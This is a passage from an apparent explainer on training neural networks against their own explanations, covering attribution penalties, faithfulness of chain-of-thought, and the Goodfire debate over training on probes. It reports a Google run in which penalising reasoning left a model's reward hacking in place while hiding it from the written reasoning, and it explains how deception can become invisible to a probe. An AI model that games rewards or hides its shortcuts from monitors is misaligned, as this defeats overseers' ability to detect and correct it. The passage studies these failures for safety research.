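| Masks and scales | The one in training or an earlier copy | No, if the scores count as constants |
| Token rewards | Usually a separate reward model | Sometimes, through the text it reads |
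| Attribution penalty | The one in training | Yes |
| Explanation matching | The one in training | Yes |

### Whether LFP makes networks easier to explain

LFP tends to produce sparser weights, which might make a network easier to explain because fewer connections matter. The two-input neuron used earlier to compare weight-scaled and ordinary gradient descent shows how this could work. After ordinary gradient descent, its inputs contribute 1.58 and 0.42, so the first receives 79% of the relevance. After weight-scaled gradient descent, they contribute 1.79 and 0.21, and the first receives about 90%.

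The second explanation is simpler but no more faithful. The neuron has no activation function, so in both cases removing an input lowers the output by exactly that input's relevance. Sparse weights also don't guarantee that a network relies on the right features, because it could use all of its few connections for a shortcut.

Weber and colleagues measured the distribution of weights and how many they could prune, but the main text of their paper reports no test of explanation quality, so it is unknown how LFP affects it. One could test this directly by training the same network with LFP and with gradient descent, matching the two for accuracy, and deleting the inputs that rank highest in each network's heatmaps. Adding a network trained with weight-scaled gradient descent would help separate the effect of sparsity from that of LFP's propagation rules.

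### A penalty on written reasoning

Training a network to give better explanations can improve the explanations without improving the reasons behind its output. Researchers have trained networks to change their heatmaps while keeping their predictions. The gradient penalties in the earlier section on irrelevant inputs can fail in a similar way, because a network can have a small gradient at every training example and still depend on the penalised input.

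The clearest recent example involves a different kind of explanation, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. This reasoning can be misleading even without a penalty. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) describes models that answered "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. Some systematically answered yes to both or no to both, and wrote plausible arguments each time. The rate of these contradictory answers reached 13% for one production model, but was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning turned on.

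In October 2026, Google described a training run that had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. It was a small run and not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

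- words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning
- features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent
- the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

Openly discussed shortcuts therefore became much less visible, but the model did not take fewer shortcuts. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 by the end, with unmentioned ones rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from about 89 to 80. The model may have kept mentioning many of its shortcuts but used fewer of the telltale words.

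In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, such words appeared about equally often throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though it comes from one pair of runs.

If training penalizes a model for mentioning a shortcut, using the shortcut without mentioning it can still earn the most reward. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.6 points on average, a shortcut earns 1, and mentioning the shortcut subtracts 0.5. A shortcut the model mentions then earns 0.5, less than an honest attempt, but one it doesn't mention still earns 1, the highest score.

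### What carries over to attribution

For any type of explanation, a lower penalty shows that the explanation has changed, but only a separate measurement can show whether the behaviour has changed too. Google could detect the silent hacks because it looked for signs of them in the solutions as well as the reasoning. A researcher who trains with an attribution penalty likewise needs evidence from a source other than the attributions.

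The numbers don't carry over, because heatmaps and written reasoning are produced differently. A language model's written reasoning can leave out a step that influenced the answer. Cheng notes that models differ in how well they can control their written reasoning, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on a test of this ability than any current model. A heatmap, by contrast, is computed from the same weights and activations that produce the network's output, so changing the heatmap requires changing the network.

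This makes attributions harder to separate from the prediction, but training can still distort them. Conservation, for example, fixes only the total relevance, not which inputs receive it. An attribution penalty also puts more direct pressure on the explanation than a reward does. A reward can strengthen only the text that a model happens to write, whereas the penalty's gradient shows how to change every weight to improve the heatmap.

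Attribution penalties can work, despite the Google result. On Decoy MNIST, penalising attribution to the grey squares fully restored test accuracy. The network had a good alternative, because a digit can be recognised from its shape alone. In the Google run, the intended solution was presumably harder to find than a shortcut that the attributions didn't reveal. A penalty is more likely to work when the intended solution is easy to find.

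### Training stated reasons to match attributions

Training can try to make an explanation more accurate instead of penalising it. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) trained language models to give reasons that relied on the same words in the question as their answers did.

They used multiple-choice questions, and the explanations came after the answers:

1. The model answers a question, and an attribution method scores how much each word of the question contributed to the answer.
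2. The model writes five explanations of the answer, and the same method scores how much each word of the question contributed to each explanation.
3. The program ranks the words by both sets of scores and computes the rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.
4. The explanation with the highest correlation becomes the preferred one, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected one.
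5. Direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of texts, makes the preferred explanation more likely relative to the rejected one.

In one example, a model chose the answer "windy" mainly because of words such as "sails". Its best explanation (correlation 0.25) was about wind filling the sails, while its worst (0.08) emphasised calm seas.

The table shows the average correlation on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, for two Llama models. In the middle column, the original model answers the question and the trained model explains the answer. In the last column, the trained model does both.

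| Model and attribution method | Before training | Trained explainer only | Trained model throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, LIME | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| 8 billion parameters, integrated gradients | 0.425 | 0.427 | 0.437 |
| 3 billion parameters, LIME | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |
| 3 billion parameters, integrated gradients | 0.367 | 0.372 | 0.419 |

The correlations rose only slightly, and the LIME ones remained low. Some of the paper's percentages make the gains look larger. For the 8-billion-parameter model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the paper reports that training nearly doubled the worst explanations' average score. That score went from −0.019 to 0.018, and both values are close to no correlation. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the worst explanations' average rose only from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

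The middle column helps show what training changed. If the model had only learned to describe its original reasons better, the trained explainer should do almost as well with the original model's answers as with its own. It does for the larger model with LIME, but in the other three rows most of the gain disappears. Admoni and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the two models. Another possibility is that training also changed which words the answers depend on, so that the answers moved closer to the explanations as well as the explanations closer to the answers.

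Choosing between good and bad explanations was essential. When the researchers trained the larger model to imitate only the best ones, its average LIME correlation fell from 0.182 to 0.107. A good explanation can show the model what to write without teaching it to base its text on the right words.

#### New questions and new attribution methods

The improvement carried over to other questions. After training on ARC-Easy, the larger model's correlation rose from 0.195 to 0.217 on CODAH, a set of sentence-completion questions, and from 0.118 to 0.133 on harder science questions. Its accuracy on the harder science questions fell from 76.2% to 73.5%, but the test had only about 260 questions, so the drop could be due to chance.

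The improvement appeared mainly when models were scored with the same attribution method used to train them, whether LIME or integrated gradients. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different kinds of importance and recommend choosing the method whose assumptions fit the purpose.

LIME and integrated gradients may agree less about which explanations are honest than the paper suggests. They ranked the same explanation as most honest about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would produce the same figures on average, though the paper calls this moderate agreement.

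Admoni and colleagues argue that training did not exploit quirks of one method, because it also improved cosine similarity, an agreement measure they had not trained on. This is weak evidence, because cosine similarity and the rank correlation compare the same two sets of attribution scores, so an error in those scores would affect both. The largest improvement, reported as 92.8%, was also small in absolute terms, from 0.011 to 0.021.

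Human readers could not have distinguished the original models' explanations from the trained models' by plausibility. Three people rated 80 explanations, and the average was 2.92 out of 3 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones. Agreement with the attributions was also unrelated to whether the answer was right. Before training, the larger model's average agreement on ECQA was 0.186 for correct answers and 0.182 for wrong ones.

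### The debate over training on a model's internals

A related debate in 2026 was about whether to train language models on information from inside the network. This information can be an attribution or the output of a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's activations to detect something such as a false statement.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues for this kind of training in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Its approach, intentional design, is to examine what a model would learn from each training example and then select what the model should learn. In the essay's example, ordinary training on texts that solve mathematics problems in the style of a pirate improves the model's mathematics but also teaches it to talk like a pirate.

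To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into features with recognisable meanings. Each feature k has a direction v_k in the space of activations and a strength f_k for each token. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, the feature's score is

average over tokens of f_k · (v_k · g)

This is gradient times input, with a feature as the input and the loss as the output. A negative score means that strengthening the feature would lower the loss, so training is likely to strengthen it. In the pirate example, the scores also revealed unintended lessons, such as using encouraging language and starting sentences with "So".

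Simply removing the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work. According to Goodfire, the model learns another way to represent the style because the training text still rewards that style. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this by "not fighting backprop", which means leaving the model an acceptable way to fit the data.

#### The loss of an auditing tool

Critics object that training on an interpretability tool will eventually break it. If a probe for deception contributes to the loss, training can make the model less deceptive or make its deception invisible to the probe, and both lower the loss equally. In the second case, the developers would lose a tool they might have used to examine the finished model. For this reason, some AI safety researchers want to keep interpretability out of training and use it only for audits.

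Goodfire accepts that naive versions have this problem but reports that simple changes can avoid it. In its work on reducing false statements, the reward came from a probe that read the activations of a frozen copy of the model. Training could change the text the model wrote but not how the copy processed that text. The method kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. Surprisingly, the probe could also still detect false statements from the trained model's own activations.

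That last result matters most for auditing, because an auditor needs to examine the trained model rather than the frozen one that preceded it. But the result covers only one behaviour, and false statements may be easier to detect than attempts at concealment. The company also has a commercial interest in the approach, and the essay presents proposals for keeping audits reliable as hypothetical.

#### The case for more research

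Supporters of the research point out that ordinary training also optimises imperfect signals. A model trained on human ratings can learn to please the raters, yet developers still use ratings. A reward model is even a kind of probe, since it often computes its score with a single linear layer on top of a network's last activations. Experiments are needed to show whether signals from deeper inside a network are more dangerous.

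Whether to train against a probe depends partly on whether a fresh probe works after training has defeated the old one. If it does, the information is still there and the auditor has lost little. It also depends on whether it helps to use the probe only as a reward, without passing gradients through it. Some researchers expect this to be gentler. Others expect a reward to teach evasion that works against many probes, while gradients through one probe would mostly defeat that probe alone. Repeatedly retraining the probe during training might prevent simple forms of evasion, but it could also push the model toward representations that no probe can read.

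This is a good argument for small experiments, but a weaker one for using the methods on the most capable models, where developers might not be able to tell that an experiment had failed.

### Which part of the system the signal updates

The outcome may also depend on which part of the system the signal changes. Suppose an agent has one part that predicts what will happen and another that judges how good the predicted outcome is. An interpretability tool reads the predicting part, and its signal updates only the judging part. Training then has no direct way to make the predictions harder to read. If the agent expects that a plan will deceive someone, the tool can detect this, and the agent learns to value the plan less while still predicting the deception.

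Human compassion may work somewhat like this. People can feel distress when they believe a faraway friend is suffering, and the distress changes what they want more than what they believe.

The separation doesn't rule out every failure. If the agent happens to consider a deceptive plan that the tool misses, the plan earns a good reward and the agent will choose it more often. Training on the signal can therefore teach the agent to use a blind spot that the signal didn't create.

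Current language models use the same weights for predicting and for choosing, so they have no clear division between the two. Gradient routing, a method that limits which weights an example can update, might create one. It is unclear whether a model has separate weights for its goals, or whether a model built to have them would perform as well as one without them.

An attribution penalty differs in the same way from a probe on a frozen copy of the network, because the penalty is computed from the same weights it updates, while the frozen copy never changes.

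### Checks kept out of training

A trustworthy check has to use evidence that training did not optimise, such as a second explanation method. Goodfire suggests using fast tools in training, where they have to run on every batch, and saving slow, thorough ones for a test before release. The tools must also differ in their assumptions. For example, gradient times input cannot check LRP's basic rule in a ReLU network because the two give identical scores. Goodfire acknowledges a similar limit for its own tools, many of which share an assumption about how networks represent concepts.

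Attribution methods often disagree even without this kind of training, so disagreement between two of them doesn't prove that training has corrupted one. The useful comparison is between the network before and after training, or between networks trained with and without the penalty. If the method used in training shows a large improvement and the second method shows none, as in Admoni and colleagues' experiments, the improvement may be limited to the explanation.

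Changing the input tests the network more directly. If a penalty has removed a network's reliance on the background, replacing the background should barely affect the output. The replacements should differ from any used in training. In Decoy MNIST, for example, the grey squares could take shades between the ten in the training images. To check a stated reason, a tester can change the word that supposedly decided the answer and see whether the answer changes. LIME works by hiding words, so a model trained on LIME scores needs a different test, such as replacing a word with a plausible alternative.

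Tests on shifted data don't need an explanation. The tester collects examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer, such as animals in unusual places, and measures the network's accuracy on them. A network that still relies on the shortcut should do badly. The test covers only the shortcuts that the new data disrupt, so a network can do well while relying on something that stayed the same. Admoni and colleagues' results also show that passing this test is no substitute for passing the other checks.

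Even a check that never enters the loss can become less reliable if developers use it to choose between networks. Suppose they train 20 equally good networks, run a noisy test on each and keep the one with the best result. On average, its score will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the true value by luck. A final test on fresh data, run once after all the choices are made, avoids this error.
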